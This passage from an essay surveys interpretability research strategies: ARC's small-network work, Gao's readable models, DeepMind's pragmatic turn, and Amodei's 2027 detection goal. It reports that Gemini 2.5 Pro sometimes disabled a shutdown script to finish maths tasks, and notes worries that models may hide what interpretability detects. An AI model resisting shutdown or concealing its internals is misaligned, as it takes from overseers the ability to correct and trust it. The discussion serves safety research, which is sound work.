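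However, investigators can sometimes rule something out without a full explanation. Thompson and Layzell's argument about their circuit's long-term behaviour relied only on the fact that its logic was regularly reset. A similar argument about a language model would need a property that all harmful computations of a given kind must have, and that an investigator can check for throughout the model.

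### Strategies and their critics

The main research strategies differ partly in which of these tasks they hope to accomplish.

ARC wants to understand small networks completely before attempting large ones. It thinks researchers have worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Language models can easily perform the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so a full explanation of a language model would have to cover how it performs them. ARC concludes that networks with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy to explain first. Olah's curve suggests a possible objection. If cramped networks use confused concepts, a small network could be harder to explain than the part of a large model that does the same job.

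ARC is looking for an algorithm that can deduce quantities such as a network's accuracy, or the probability of a rare output, from the network's weights. In the long run, ARC does not insist that people understand the explanation. It calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. The approach aims at the harder task, since a reliable estimate of the probability of a harmful output would cover cases too rare to appear in tests. It also avoids the limits of human memory that concern AI Frontiers. So far it works much better on random networks than on trained ones.

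Gao's strategy is to train models that are readable from the start. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works again. Without knowing why the fix worked, nobody can tell when it will fail. Full understanding should also carry over better to future systems that differ from today's. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, and that randomly chosen neurons in his sparse models are much less readable than those in the circuits he selected. He proposes starting with weaker tests and tightening them as methods improve.

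The DeepMind team objects that readable models show no sign of becoming efficient enough to replace the leading ones. Gao answers that they do not have to, because researchers would learn how to build a readable GPT-2 from a fully readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and might find patterns in it that recur in ordinary models.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is attainable in any form, because no one can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the detail relevant to one question does not help, because the answer is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If the goal is only a well-supported answer, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious strategy and the pragmatic one.

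The DeepMind team adopted the pragmatic strategy after what it considered disappointing progress towards complete reverse-engineering. The obstacles it lists include superposition, self-repair, and the growing complexity of models that reason at length and use tools. It now chooses problems relevant to safety, tests its progress on a measurable task, and tries the simplest methods first. One reason for the change was its experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. The team expected classifiers built from their features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

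One of its investigations studied a model without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This explained the behaviour well enough to predict what would stop it, but it is no evidence that the model would never resist shutdown for another reason.

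Critics think the pragmatic strategy gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simpler techniques on some task, the surviving methods will be those that improve the score, not those that produce understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have done badly under a rule that favours work that becomes useful within ten years. A commenter on Gao's post worries that using partial methods to correct models makes the models more likely to hide what the methods detect.

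The DeepMind team concedes that, in a strict sense, it has given up on complete reverse-engineering. The team still wants some researchers to pursue that goal, and some of its members think curiosity-driven work deserves more weight. But it expects such work to attract more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many people should do the ambitious work than about whether it should continue.

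### Amodei's deadline

In April 2025, Amodei announced that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting most problems is less demanding than ruling them out. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses in its safeguards.

He acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found about 3% at most. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

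Since then, researchers have used internal activity to expose a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that nobody had planted. That is progress, but Amodei's goal is to "reliably" detect "most" problems, and single cases do not establish a success rate. Researchers can measure a rate by planting flaws, though only for the kinds of flaw they think to plant. Barez and colleagues still find in 2026 that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do and usually scale poorly with size. On this evidence, the field has not reached Amodei's goal and has little time left to do so.

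Amodei also bet that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models. In the same essay, he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts proved right, the diagnostic tools would arrive three to nine years after the systems that most need them. He therefore proposed using export controls on chips to preserve a lead over China, and using part of that lead, perhaps a year or two, to work on interpretability before going further.
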